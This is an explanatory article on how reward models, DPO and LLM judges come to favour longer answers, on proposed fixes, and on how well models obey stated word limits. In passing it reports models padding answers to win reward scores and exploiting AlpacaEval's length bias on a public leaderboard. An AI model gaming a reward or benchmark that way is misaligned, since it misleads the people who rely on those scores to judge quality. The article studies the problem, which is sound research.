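# Stating response length in the prompt instead of leaving it to a learned reward

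## How learned rewards come to favour long answers

Language models such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude first learn to predict text from a very large body of writing. Developers then tune them on judgements about which of two answers to a question is better. The judgements come from people or from other AI systems, and both have often picked the longer answer. Researchers call a preference for longer answers length bias when it goes beyond what their content justifies. The bias can occur in a human rater, in an AI system acting as judge, or in a program that learned to score answers from such judgements. A longer answer may deserve to win because it contains more of what the reader wanted, but preferring one whose extra words add nothing teaches models to pad. One proposed remedy is to state the wanted length in the prompt.

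### From preference pairs to a score

A learned reward is trained on preference pairs, each consisting of a prompt and two answers, one of which is labelled as preferred. Some labels come from paid raters, others from votes on web forums or from a second language model.

A reward model turns such pairs into numbers. It is usually a language model that developers have adapted to output a single score for an answer instead of more text. To connect scores with labels, they use a formula that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 for ranking things by paired comparison:

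$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}}$$

Here *x* is the prompt, *y₁* and *y₂* are the two answers, *r* is the score, and the left side is the probability that a rater prefers *y₁*. This probability depends only on the gap between the scores. Equal scores give 50%, a lead of one point gives 73%, and a lead of three points gives 95%. Training adjusts the scores to make the observed labels as probable as possible, which pushes winners' scores above losers' scores. The formula doesn't include the reason an answer won, so any feature more common in winners than in losers can raise the score.

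In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the language model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and training shifts the language model towards answers that score well. A penalty limits how far the language model moves from its starting point.

Direct preference optimization (DPO) does without the separate reward model. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, started from the fact that the language model with the best balance of reward and drift has a known form: its probability for an answer equals the starting model's probability times $e^{r/\beta}$, divided by a term that depends only on the prompt. Solving for *r* expresses the score through the two models' probabilities, and the prompt term cancels when one answer's score is subtracted from the other's. What remains is a quantity that training can minimise directly:

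$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = \mathbb{E}\left[\log\left(1 + \left(\frac{q(y_l)}{q(y_w)}\right)^{\beta}\right)\right], \qquad q(y) = \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_0(y \mid x)}$$

The winner is $y_w$ and the loser $y_l$. The model in training gives an answer the probability $\pi_\theta$, and the frozen starting model gives it $\pi_0$, so $q$ is the factor by which training has made that answer more or less likely. The constant $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty for drifting from the starting model, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over all pairs. The loss shrinks as the winner's $q$ grows relative to the loser's. Each update makes the winner more likely and the loser less likely, with more weight on pairs that the model still ranks the wrong way round. If the winners in the data are mostly the longer answers, DPO passes that preference for length directly to the model, without a reward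 model.

### Judges and win rates

Human labels are slow and expensive to collect, so developers often ask a language model, called an LLM judge, which of two answers is better. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023), an early systematic study of the practice, found that verdicts from GPT-4, then OpenAI's strongest model, matched human verdicts more than 80% of the time, about as often as people agree with one another.

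LLM judges label preference pairs for training and also grade finished models. The usual grade is the win rate, the share of prompts on which the judge prefers a model's answer to that of a fixed baseline. A judge biased towards long answers can therefore lead a model to pad its answers during training, then give it a higher win rate for the padding.

In 2023, some language models used as judges preferred longer answers even when the extra text added no information. Zheng and colleagues took 23 answers that contained a numbered list, had GPT-4 reword the list without adding information, and put the reworded list in front of the original. GPT-3.5 and Claude-v1 each rated the longer version better in 91.3% of cases, while GPT-4 did so in 8.7%.

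Evidence on whether recent judges favour longer answers is mixed. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) ran 21 judges, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, on a standard set of chat questions. It correlated each judge's verdicts with the difference in length between the two answers, and no correlation exceeded 0.011, which is close to zero. *Judging the Judges* (Soumik, 2026) used 50 pairs in which one answer was a padded version of the other, about 2.8 times as long, so a fair judge should call a tie. On a scale where +1 means always choosing the longer answer and −1 always the shorter, Claude Sonnet 4 scored −0.12 and GPT-4o −0.04, so neither favoured the padded version. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored +0.24, Gemini 2.5 Pro +0.40 and Llama 3.3 +0.44.

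All five of Soumik's judges were also among the 21, so the disagreement must come from differences between the tests. Ordinary answers differ in many ways, which can hide a judge's preference for padding. Soumik's pairs isolate that preference, though 50 pairs is a small sample and none of the five judges is a 2026 model. The near-zero correlations are reassuring about ordinary comparisons, but they do not show that a judge has no preference for filler.

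### How the preference reaches the trained model

*A Long Way to Go* (Singhal, Xu and colleagues, 2023) tracked length from the labels through the reward model into the trained language model. It is the standard early measurement of this whole chain, but it is now dated because it used 7-billion-parameter models from 2023. It covered three datasets. WebGPT contains human judgments of answers to open questions, Stack contains technical answers ranked by forum votes, and RLCD contains conversations with machine-made labels. Lengths below are in tokens, the words and word fragments that a model reads and writes.

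| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs in which the longer answer won | 55.7% | 59.6% | 63.1% |
| Correlation of score with length | 0.72 | 0.55 | 0.67 |
| Mean answer length before and after RLHF | 100 → 230 | 203 → 257 | 59 → 94 |
| Win rate over the starting model, learned reward | 58% | 58% | 63% |
| Win rate over the starting model, length-only reward | 56% | 59% | 64% |

The labels favour longer answers only modestly, but the reward model's scores favour them strongly. Of the three datasets, WebGPT has the most even labels and the strongest link between score and length. Singhal and colleagues traced this stronger preference to what is easy for the reward model to learn. On most pairs, its two scores stayed close together throughout training, so it barely distinguished the better answer from the worse one. When it did predict confidently, it usually favoured the longer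 answer, and most of its confident mistakes were on pairs where the shorter one had won. On WebGPT it picked the right winner 61.5% of the time, only about six points better than always choosing the longer answer.

To measure how much of the score gain from reinforcement learning came from longer answers, Singhal and colleagues grouped answers into 20-token length bands and compared scores within each band before and after training. With length matched, only 2% of the gain remained on WebGPT, 27% on RLCD, and 53% on Stack, where answers were already close to the length cap before training.

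Singhal and colleagues also replaced the learned reward with one based only on hitting a target length, between 120 and 250 tokens depending on the dataset. This did about as well as the learned reward (see the table's last two rows). They acknowledged that the LLM judge used to calculate the win rates may also have had a length bias, but that cannot fully explain the result. On WebGPT, picking the longest of eight answers from the starting model gave 141 tokens and a win rate of 48%, while training on the length-only reward gave 118 tokens and 56%. They suspected that the penalty for drifting from the starting model made the model fill the extra length with description instead of repetition.

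Balancing the preference data by length helped on some datasets, but it did not always stop reward scores from tracking length. Singhal and colleagues dropped pairs until the longer answer won as often as the shorter one. On Stack, the resulting model wrote shorter answers than the model it started from and still beat the standard RLHF model 57% of the time. On WebGPT, the reward model's accuracy fell to 52.6%, barely above chance. On RLCD, scores still correlated with length at 0.62, almost as strongly as before.

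### Lengthening answers while holding correctness fixed

A correlation between score and length does not prove that a reward model is biased, because longer answers are sometimes better. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, avoided this problem by using school mathematics problems, where an answer can get longer without becoming more or less correct. They had a small Llama model attempt each problem 100 times and kept one correct and one wrong solution. The correct solutions averaged 171 words and the wrong ones 184. The same model then rewrote each correct solution with more explanation and context but the same result, raising the average to 477 words. Five reward models scored all three versions.

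They asked that verbosity alone should not make a wrong answer win, which is a narrower requirement than ignoring length entirely. A reward model should therefore prefer the correct solution equally often in its short and long forms. The table gives the share of problems on which each model scored the correct solution above the wrong one.

| Reward model | Short correct solution | Lengthened correct solution |
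|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa (2023) | 49.5% | 83.7% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 79.3% | 67.5% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 84.9% | 71.0% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 81.2% | 56.2% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 75.2% | 67.7% |

The old DeBERTa model is a classic example of length bias. It could not distinguish correct solutions from incorrect ones at ordinary length, and it seemed to do so on long solutions only because it favoured long text. When Fein and colleagues edited its internal activations to remove the direction that separates long solutions from short ones, its accuracy on the long solutions fell to 46.6%, about chance.

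The four newer models instead favour short answers too strongly. Their developers had curated the training data to remove the preference for verbose answers, and Fein and colleagues conclude that this can overcorrect. The AllenAI model scored a wrong solution above the correct one on 18.8% of problems when the correct one was short and on 43.8% when it was long. A grader might fairly mark down a correct 477-word solution to a school problem, but not below a wrong one.

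The same four models still gave higher scores to longer answers on RewardBench 2, a general benchmark for reward models, with rank correlations between 0.27 and 0.47 (DeBERTa's was 0.61). Some of that correlation may be justified, because answer quality was not held fixed. A reward model can evidently penalise padding in arithmetic and still reward length elsewhere, so it is too simple to say that current models favour long answers. *Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026) nonetheless treats the link between reward and length as a recurring flaw of both RLHF and DPO.

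An obvious fix is to subtract a fixed amount from the reward for every token. In one test on a 3-billion-parameter model, this penalty shortened the average answer from 204 tokens to 170, but the model's expressed confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84 and its accuracy on open trivia questions fell from 56% to 41%. Training without the penalty changed neither confidence nor accuracy, so the penalty was the cause. The reward model also favours traits that are correlated with length, such as sounding sure, and taking length out of the score shifted the pressure onto those traits. The test used one small model and one reward model, and the size of the effect may well differ elsewhere.

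### A request with no fixed length

*Following Length Constraints in Instructions* (2024), a paper from Meta's AI laboratory, uses the example "Give me information about Coco Gauff", the American tennis player. A suitable answer could be a few sentences, a page or many pages. According to the paper, the right length often depends on the setting, which the request doesn't mention. A reply heard from a voice assistant, for example, should not be as long as one read on a laptop. A rater who isn't told the setting has to guess it, and the label reflects that guess as well as the rater's judgement of quality. The reward model isn't told the setting either, so it learns a single compromise on length for listeners and readers.

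## Three views on where the length of an answer should be decided

Three parties could decide the length of the reply about Coco Gauff. Users can ask for a length in the prompt. Researchers can take length out of the scores that guide training and rank models, so that only content counts. Developers can choose a default length for prompts that don't state one. A developer could combine all three approaches, but the people who argue for each disagree about why models write so much, and therefore about how to fix it.

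### Deciding length in the prompt

Meta's *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* argues that the expected length of an answer is "ill-defined in many queries". If so, more careful labelling would not uncover the correct length for those queries, because there isn't one. The paper objects to earlier remedies on the same ground. A length penalty trains the model towards an assumed best length, so it replaces one fixed habit with another that produces shorter answers.

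They propose stating the length limit in the prompt. A sentence such as "The answer should be 300 words or less" gives the rater, the model and the judge the same target. Anyone can check whether an answer meets the limit by counting words, and a model gains nothing by padding past it. They use such limits in testing and in training, where length-instruction fine-tuning (LIFT) adds them to existing preference pairs.

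Pitis, Xiao and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Context-Aware Preference Modeling for Language Models*, make the same case for any missing context. The better answer to a medical question may depend on whether a doctor is asking, and they argue that many, perhaps most, preference labels would flip if the circumstances changed. They cite earlier studies in which two human raters agreed on only about 65% of pairs. They propose to fix the context first and only then judge which answer is better, and they show how the error splits between the two steps:

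$$\left|\Delta - \hat{\Delta}\right| \;\le\; \left|\Delta_c - \hat{\Delta}_c\right| + \left|\hat{\Delta}_c - \hat{\Delta}_{\hat{c}}\right|$$

Here $\Delta$ is the true difference in value between two answers, and a hat marks an estimate. The user has context $c$ in mind, and the reward model assumes context $\hat{c}$. The first term on the right is the error in comparing the answers when the context is known. The second is the error from assuming the wrong context. Stating a length removes the part of the second term that concerns length. If the user states nothing, the whole term remains.

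*Contextualized Evaluations* (Malaviya, Chang and colleagues, 2024) tested how missing context affects comparisons of language models. The researchers classified 76% of 3,580 prompts from five evaluation datasets as open-ended. Three language models agreed that 1,881 of the prompts needed more context. For these, the researchers generated follow-up questions with answers, including questions about the desired length, and showed them to the judges. Agreement rose by 3 to 10 percentage points among LLM judges and by 3 to 5 among people. Judges also cited style and other surface features less often, and some pairs of models swapped places in the ranking. Because each prompt gained about nine question-answer pairs on average, the experiment does not isolate the effect of stating a length.

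The argument is weaker for prompts that imply a length without stating one. Under the guidelines for *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025), a public human preference dataset, raters judge verbosity against the length that the prompt leads them to expect. For a yes-or-no question, a bare "yes" is succinct, while restating the question and explaining the answer is verbose. About 27% of the prompts that Malaviya and colleagues sorted were closed-ended in this sense. The expected length is clear enough for these prompts that a reward model is wrong if it still scores the longer answer higher.

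### Correcting the score

People who want to correct the score treat all length bias as this kind of mistake. Developers ask raters which answer is better, but the ratings partly reflect which answer is longer. Users rarely say how long an answer should be. In AlpacaEval, a benchmark in which an LLM judge compares models' answers with a baseline's, only three of the 805 prompts state a length, so a remedy that works only when users state one would do nothing for the other 802.

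The best evidence for this view is how far training overshoots the raters' preferences. *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (Park, Rafailov and colleagues, 2024) uses two datasets in which the winning answers were on average only 5% and 8% longer than the losing ones. After DPO training on these datasets, a model wrote answers about twice as long as those it was trained on. The raters' slight preference for longer answers is weak evidence that they wanted answers that long, since most of the answers they compared were much shorter.

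Park and colleagues subtract a fixed amount $\alpha$ per token from the reward and then repeat the derivation of DPO. The result is the ordinary DPO loss with one extra factor:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}\left[\log\left(1 + \left(\frac{q(y_l)}{q(y_w)}\right)^{\beta} e^{-\alpha\left(|y_w| - |y_l|\right)}\right)\right]$$

The bars denote length in tokens, and the other symbols are the same as before. The extra factor is below 1 when the winner is the longer answer, which reduces the pair's influence on training, and above 1 when the winner is shorter, which increases it. The model therefore learns most from pairs where the rater chose the shorter answer, a choice that a preference for length cannot explain.

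On a 2.8-billion-parameter model, the length correction made answers much shorter without a statistically significant change in win rate, even though the judge, GPT-4, tended to favour longer answers. Park and colleagues also compared models whose answers had the same average length. Models with the correction and a weak penalty for drifting from the starting model had win rates nearly 20% higher on dialogue and nearly 15% higher on summaries than models with a strong drift penalty and no correction.

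In *ODIN*, Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2024) corrected for length inside the reward model by giving it two outputs. They trained the sum of the two to predict the raters' choices, with an extra term in the training objective that pushes one output to track length and the other to be uncorrelated with it. During reinforcement learning they discard the length output and reward the language model only on the other, which they take to measure quality.

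Removing length from the reward lowered accuracy on held-out pairs only from 70.1% to 69.2%, while a rank correlation between score and length fell from 0.42 to 0.01. Accuracy should have fallen much further if raters had mainly wanted length. Eight students who compared answers of similar average length also preferred those from models trained with the corrected reward. The correction was less complete than the correlation suggests, though, because a score can be uncorrelated with length across all prompts and still favour the longer of two answers to the same prompt. The corrected model agreed with raters on 82.4% of pairs in which they had preferred the longer answer and on 45.4% of those in which they had preferred the shorter one. It therefore still chose the longer answer in roughly 73% of pairs, down from 78% before the correction, although raters had done so in only 66%.

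A fixed penalty per token may also be the wrong form of correction. Zhao, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF*, fitted a curve relating answer length to reward score. The score rose steeply with length among short answers, then levelled off, and in some cases fell slightly for very long ones. The researchers treated the curve as a bias to be removed, but a preference among readers for fuller answers up to a point would produce the same curve.

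*Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024) adjusts rankings for length, using regression to estimate what a model's win rate would have been if both answers had been equally long. The original AlpacaEval left length uncontrolled because human raters, like its automated judge, preferred longer answers. One reason for the correction is that a length bias can be harmless in a one-off comparison but matter a great deal once developers optimise for the result. After AlpacaEval became a public leaderboard, models exploited the bias to a degree that Dubois and colleagues think human raters would not have rewarded.

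The preference for longer answers also appears in research published since 2024. *Preferred, Not Safer* (2026), a study of answers to clinical cases, found that the preferred answers were systematically longer and tended to score worse on the safety-critical parts of the grading rubric. This suggests that, at least in medicine, longer answers are not reliably better.

Taking length out of the score is a problem when the user has asked for a particular length. Dubois and colleagues acknowledge that their method assumes one wants to compare models as if their answers were equally long. Cai, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Disentangling Length Bias in Preference Learning via Response-Conditioned Modeling*, go further and call it "not always reasonable" to force quality and length apart. If a prompt asks for 100 words, an answer of 400 words is worse because of its length. They want a reward model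 that separates the meaning of an answer from the length requested for it, a position between the first two views.

### Leaving length to the default

On the third view, length is part of what people want, and their preference for longer answers is at least partly sincere. Researchers concede this more often than they argue for it. For example, Meta's *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* ends by allowing that length bias may come from "a natural human preference for longer and more detailed responses". More recently, *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) found that length was more strongly associated with people's ratings than any other feature measured. This supports the view, although an association cannot separate a real wish for detail from a habit of being impressed by it.

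If the preference is sincere, a correction that treats all of it as error removes something people value. A length instruction doesn't have this problem, but it helps only the people who give one. Everyone else still gets whatever length the model has learned, and someone has to choose that default.

Developers sometimes make that choice in writing. In Claude 3's system prompt, the text placed before every conversation, Anthropic told the model to give concise answers to very simple questions and thorough answers to complex or open-ended ones. This instruction guides length for users who don't give their own. It depends on the question but not on the reader's situation, so someone listening to the answer gets the same length as someone reading it on a laptop if they ask the same thing.

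If nobody sets a default length explicitly, training on pooled labels determines it. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, analysed what a reward model learns when labels depend on hidden context, meaning information missing from its input. Their example is a chatbot for college applicants, most of whom come from high-income families. Most raters prefer other content to information about a grant for low-income students, so the chatbot learns to leave it out, which greatly harms the few who need it.

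They proved that training with the Bradley-Terry formula ranks answers by their Borda count, the average probability across all raters that an answer beats the alternatives. The Borda count measures how often people prefer an answer, but not how much it matters to them. A length that someone wants but doesn't state is hidden context in this sense, and a length instruction makes it explicit.

### An example with 100 users

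In this invented example, 100 users send the same request. Sixty want a long answer and 40 want a short one, and each picks the kind they want 90% of the time. In the pooled labels, the long answer wins 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 58% of comparisons. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, this gives a score gap of ln(0.58/0.42) = 0.32 in favour of the long answer. If each prompt states the wanted length, each group's labels favour that length nine to one, which gives a gap of ln 9 = 2.2.

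The effect on the trained model depends on the drift penalty $\beta$. If the starting model writes long and short answers equally often, training multiplies the odds of a long answer by $e^{\text{gap}/\beta}$. The last two columns use values of $\beta$ that Park and colleagues tested.

| Labels | Comparisons won by the long answer | Score gap in favour of the long answer | Long answers after training, β = 0.5 | Long answers after training, β = 0.1 |
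|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 100 users, no length stated | 58% | 0.32 | 66% | 96% |
| The 60, prompt asks for a long answer | 90% | 2.2 | 99% | nearly 100% |
| The 40, prompt asks for a short answer | 10% | −2.2 | 1% | nearly 0% |

When the prompt states no length and $\beta$ is 0.1, training turns a 58% preference for long answers into 96% long answers. Only one label in ten in the example is mistaken. This weakens the argument from overshooting, because training can exaggerate a preference raters sincerely hold as well as one they hold by mistake.

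Subtracting 0.32 from the long answer's score removes the gap. The model then goes back to writing long and short answers at random, and on average 50 users get the length they want, compared with 59 before, so the correction does harm in this example. But the same 58 to 42 split could come from 100 users who gain nothing from the longer answer and are sometimes swayed by how thorough it looks. In that case the correction would be right. The two populations produce identical labels, so distinguishing them requires evidence beyond the labels about what people wanted, or a prompt that states the length they want.

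Stating the length helps nearly everyone who does it, but it can make the default worse for those who don't. Suppose that half of the 40 users who want short answers start asking for them. Among the users who don't state a length, 60 now want long answers and 20 want short ones, and the long answer wins 70% of their comparisons. Training the default on those labels gives a gap of 0.85 instead of 0.32, so the 20 who want short answers but don't ask are even less likely to get them.

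*MaxMin-RLHF* (Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment on film-review data with two groups of raters. The majority wanted positive text and hardly cared about length, while the minority wanted concise text and hardly cared about tone. With one reward model for both groups, the language model learned to write very positive text but not concise text. Text can be both, so the minority lost out even though its preference didn't conflict with the majority's.

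Chakraborty and colleagues also proved a lower bound on how poorly a single reward serves a group. The bound rises as the group's share of raters shrinks and as its preferences diverge from everyone else's. They propose learning several reward models and training for whichever group is served worst. For the 100 users, this rule would favour an even mix of long and short answers, while a majority rule would give everyone the long one. A developer has to choose between the rules, because the labels don't show which is fairer.

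### Where the views part

Four questions divide the three views:

- Do models obey a stated length? The example assumed that they do. Pitis and colleagues found that reward models often fail to take added context fully into account, and if a model ignores the stated length, the user is back to the pooled result.
- Is a comparison at a requested length free of length bias? A word limit stops a model from winning by running past it. It does not stop a judge from preferring the fuller of two answers that both keep to the limit.
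- What does training on stated limits change? Meta's researchers report that LIFT teaches models to keep to limits with no loss on ordinary prompts, while Cai and colleagues say that it lowers the quality of the content. A model could also learn to count words on request and go on padding whenever the request is missing.
- Who sets the default? A length instruction moves the decision to users who have a preference and take the trouble to state it. For everyone else, the raters, the researcher who corrects the score or the developer who writes the system prompt still decides.

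## How well models obey a stated length

Stating a length in the prompt helps users only if models follow it, which the example with 100 users assumed. In 2026, how well they follow it depends on the kind of instruction. The best models almost always keep a short answer within a word range. Exact word counts are much harder to hit, and several of the strongest models exceeded a 3,000-word limit on most attempts.

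### Scoring an answer against its limit

The simplest measure is the violation rate, the share of responses that exceed the stated limit. Meta's researchers used it on their length-limited version of AlpacaEval, where models often broke the limit. The rate is easy to understand, but it doesn't distinguish an answer one word over the limit from one three times the limit.

Absolute error is the number of words by which an answer misses its target. Missing by 30 words matters a lot when the target is 40 and hardly at all when it is 3,000, so researchers usually divide the error by the target. *LARFT* (2026), a method for training models to hit a word count, sets the reward to 1 minus this fraction, with a minimum of zero.

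Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *LIFEBENCH*, the broadest test of length instructions so far, kept the sign of the error. They call the result Length Deviation (LD):

$$\text{LD} = \frac{L_{\text{output}} - L_{\text{constraint}}}{L_{\text{constraint}}}$$

Here $L_{\text{output}}$ is the length of the answer and $L_{\text{constraint}}$ is the length in the instruction. Averages of LD can mislead, because an empty answer (−100%) and one of twice the requested length (+100%) average out to a perfect zero. Zhang and colleagues therefore convert each deviation into a Length Score (LS) between 0 and 100 before averaging. For an instruction to write exactly a given number of words, the score is:

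$$\text{LS} = \begin{cases} 100\,e^{5\,\text{LD}} & \text{if } \text{LD} < 0 \\ 100\,e^{-2\,\text{LD}} & \text{if } \text{LD} \ge 0 \end{cases}$$

For "at most" instructions, every answer within the limit scores 100 and the second line applies to longer ones. For "at least" instructions, every answer that reaches the minimum scores 100 and the first line applies to shorter ones.

If the stated length is 200 words, a 260-word answer has an LD of 60/200 = 0.3 and scores 100 × e^(−0.6) = 54.9 for "equal to". A 140-word answer has an LD of −0.3 and scores 100 × e^(−1.5) = 22.3.

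| Answer | LD | "Equal to 200" | "At most 200" | "At least 200" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 140 words | −30% | 22.3 | 100 | 22.3 |
| 200 words | 0% | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 260 words | +30% | 54.9 | 54.9 | 100 |

The formula in *LARFT* would give the 140-word and 260-word answers the same reward, 0.7. Zhang and colleagues penalise short answers more because a user can delete extra text but has to write whatever is missing. A model that is unsure of its own word count therefore scores best by aiming slightly too high, which is awkward for a measure of obedience when the original complaint is that models write too much.

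The paper is also inconsistent about how heavily its score penalises answers that run over. The formula uses a constant of 2, but the worked example gives 22.3 for a 50% overshoot, which fits a constant of 3. With a constant of 2, the score would be 36.8. Both constants penalise overshooting less than undershooting.

### What counts as a word

All these measures need a word count, and researchers count words differently. Take the sentence "The well-known test doesn't end before 5:30 today."

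| Counting rule | Count |
|---|---|
| Pieces of text separated by spaces | 8 |
| Unbroken runs of letters, digits and apostrophes | 10 |
| Word tokenizer that splits "doesn't" into "does" and "n't", ignoring punctuation | 9 |
| Characters, including spaces | 50 |
| Model tokens | Varies by model |

For English, Zhang and colleagues used the rule in the second row, which counts "well-known" and "5:30" as two words each. For Chinese, they counted characters. Zhan, Hu and colleagues (2026) studied how phrasing affects obedience in *When Verifiable Counts Depend on Wording*. They separated words at spaces and counted everything visible in the output, so a hash sign that marks a heading counts as a word if a space follows it.

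If a prompt asks for exactly eight words, the example sentence passes under the first rule and fails under the next two. Prompts rarely specify which rule applies, so some failures on exact counts may come from disagreement about what counts as a word. The choice of rule matters much less for a limit of 300 words, because it can only affect whether answers close to the limit pass.

*Length Value Model* (2026) reran the LIFEBench tasks with the same target numbers but measured them in each model's own tokens instead of words, because tokens determine how much computation an answer takes. It warns that the resulting scores are not comparable with the word-based ones. Models also divide the same text into different tokens, so a limit of 200 tokens means a slightly different length for each model.

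### Maximums, minimums and exact counts

LIFEBench has 360 tasks, half in English and half in Chinese: 120 open questions, 120 creative writing tasks, 80 reasoning problems and 40 summaries. Zhang and colleagues combined each task with three kinds of instruction ("equal to", "at most" and "at least") and ten target lengths, doubling from 16 to 8,192 words, for a total of 10,800 prompts. They tested 26 models, all from spring 2025 or earlier, so the scores describe an older generation of models.

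Average scores on "equal to" instructions across all ten targets were low. OpenAI's o3-mini led with 75.4, followed by Claude 3.7 Sonnet in its thinking mode with 61.3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro with 60.0. The other 23 models scored below 60, and Mistral-7B came last with 26.7. On "at most" instructions, scores ran from 99.9 for ByteDance's Doubao-1.5-Pro down to 79.7 for Suri-I-ORPO, a small model specialised in long texts. On "at least" instructions, o3-mini led with 97.0 and Mistral-7B was again last with 63.0.

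The averages don't show how much a model's score depends on the target length. The table gives Length Scores for o3-mini and for GPT-4o, a more typical model of the time.

| Model and instruction | 16 words | 256 words | 1,024 words | 4,096 words | 8,192 words |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini, equal to | 96.7 | 79.4 | 77.8 | 66.9 | 16.7 |
| o3-mini, at most | 99.2 | 99.9 | 97.9 | 100 | 100 |
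| o3-mini, at least | 100 | 100 | 98.6 | 97.0 | 76.2 |
| GPT-4o, equal to | 57.0 | 69.6 | 69.0 | 4.1 | 1.6 |
| GPT-4o, at most | 98.4 | 91.6 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| GPT-4o, at least | 99.7 | 100 | 90.4 | 6.4 | 1.9 |

GPT-4o missed a target of exactly 8,192 words by 86% on average, which corresponds to answers of about 1,150 words. An answer of that length fails "equal to 8,192" and "at least 8,192" but satisfies "at most 8,192". GPT-4o's score of 100 on "at most 8,192" therefore shows only that it doesn't normally write that many words.

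An "at most" limit tests a model only when it is shorter than the answer the model would otherwise write, which is also the case that matters for length bias. Scores were lower at these limits. OpenAI's o1-mini scored 75.5 at 256 words, overrunning the limit by 19% on average, and Llama-3.1-8B scored 52.8 at 16 words. But most of the stronger models scored above 90 at most of the short limits, so stating a maximum already worked fairly well in 2025.

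Models miss exact word counts partly because they estimate the length of their own answers poorly. Zhang and colleagues asked each model to add its own word count to the end of its answer. The models tended to exceed short targets and underreport their word counts, and to fall short of long targets and overreport them. GLM-4-9B-Chat, a small open model, reported counts that matched the instruction even when its answers did not, which suggests that it repeated the requested number instead of counting.

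Models that reason before answering can partly work around this. In the cases that Zhang and colleagues examined, Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote a draft in its reasoning, counted the words and revised if the count was wrong. This helped somewhat with short targets but failed with long ones. Reasoning isn't sufficient, since o1-mini and DeepSeek-R1 also reason and scored only 48.3 and 47.7 on exact counts.

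The task also affects the score. Of the 26 models, 19 scored lowest when summarizing texts of 10,000 to 15,000 words. In a separate test that varied only the length of the source text, 21 models obeyed the stated length less well as the text grew. At 8,192 words, models stopped early or refused the task in more than 10% of cases on average.

### One exact count in six wordings

LIFEBench uses a fixed template for each kind of instruction, so it can't show how much a score depends on the phrasing. Zhan and colleagues tested the effect of phrasing with 100 short factual requests, each with a target of 5, 8, 10 or 12 words. They stated every target in six ways and, in June 2026, collected three answers per wording from each of thirteen models.

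| Wording of the instruction | Answers with exactly N words |
|---|---|
| "Do not fail to answer using exactly N words." | 50.1% |
| "Answer using exactly N words." | 49.5% |
| "Avoid giving an answer that is not exactly N words." | 46.9% |
| "Never use more or fewer than N words." | 40.8% |
| "Do not use more or fewer than N words." | 39.0% |
| "Avoid using any number of words other than N." | 28.9% |

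The percentages combine results from eleven models. Zhan and colleagues left out two Gemini models because their recorded answers averaged about three words regardless of the target length. A fault in how the researchers extracted the text may have caused this.

The violation rate and the absolute error give different impressions of these results. With the plain wording, half the answers broke the instruction, but the average miss was only 0.71 words. With the worst of the six wordings, the average miss was 2.96 words, which is large for a target of at most 12 words.

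A second round added four more wordings. The worst of them, "Use no word count except N", brought obedience down to 18.7%, compared with 49.2% for the plain wording in the same round. The effect also varied widely between models:

| Model (June 2026) | "Answer using exactly N words" | "Avoid using any number of words other than N" | "Use no word count except N" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 80.7% | 78.3% | 24.0% |
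| GPT-5.5 | 63.7% | 42.7% | 32.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 56.3% | 40.0% | 41.7% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 53.7% | 4.0% | 7.7% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 52.7% | 39.0% | 31.7% |
| Mistral Small | 23.7% | 9.3% | 4.0% |

Claude Opus 4.8 ranked first with the plain wording but fifth with "Use no word count except N", where Claude Sonnet 4.6 ranked first. Between those two wordings, 24.1% of the model pairs with a clear order swapped places. A leaderboard that uses a single template therefore partly measures how well each model follows that template's wording.

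Negative phrasing can't fully explain why some wordings lower obedience. Among nine models, a longer positive instruction lowered it from 54.9% to 48.2%. Another positive instruction, which put the number at the end of the sentence, lowered it to 36.7%, almost as low as the 33.8% for "Avoid using any number of words other than N". Misunderstanding is also an unlikely explanation, at least judging by how people read the wordings. Five people judged whether each wording demanded exactly N words, and all five agreed that "Your answer should have no length other than N words" did, yet models obeyed it 12.2 percentage points less often than the plain version.

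These figures probably understate what models can do when they can check their work. Zhan and colleagues ran GPT-5.5 with reasoning off and capped every output at 120 tokens, which leaves little room to draft and recount. But a user who wants a quick, short reply may well get a model running in a similar mode.

Models obey a range much more reliably than an exact count. Given a range of 8 to 12 words in plain wording, six of the models obeyed 89.4% of the time, while the same six hit an exact count in about 47% of cases. Claude Sonnet 4.6 kept within the range every time. The worst wording of the range lowered the average only to 80.6%.

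### A length limit among other rules

Real prompts often contain other rules besides a length. Vasileva (2026), in *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once*, gave 15 models 1 to 12 rules at a time. The rules came from 36 types, including word-count targets of 40 to 60, and a program checked each rule. An answer of 48 words against a target of 50 counted as a failure.

With a single rule, the models obeyed 70.7% of the time on average. With eight, they followed each rule about 41% of the time and all eight together only 5.7% of the time. The rate of following every rule fell below 50% at seven rules for GPT-5.5, the strongest model, at six for Claude Opus 4.7, and at three or fewer for 12 of the 15 models. Failures on different rules were nearly independent, so the decline came from the number of rules rather than from particular combinations. As the number grew,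 compliance fell fastest for rules that require a model to keep track of something throughout the answer, which presumably include a running word count.

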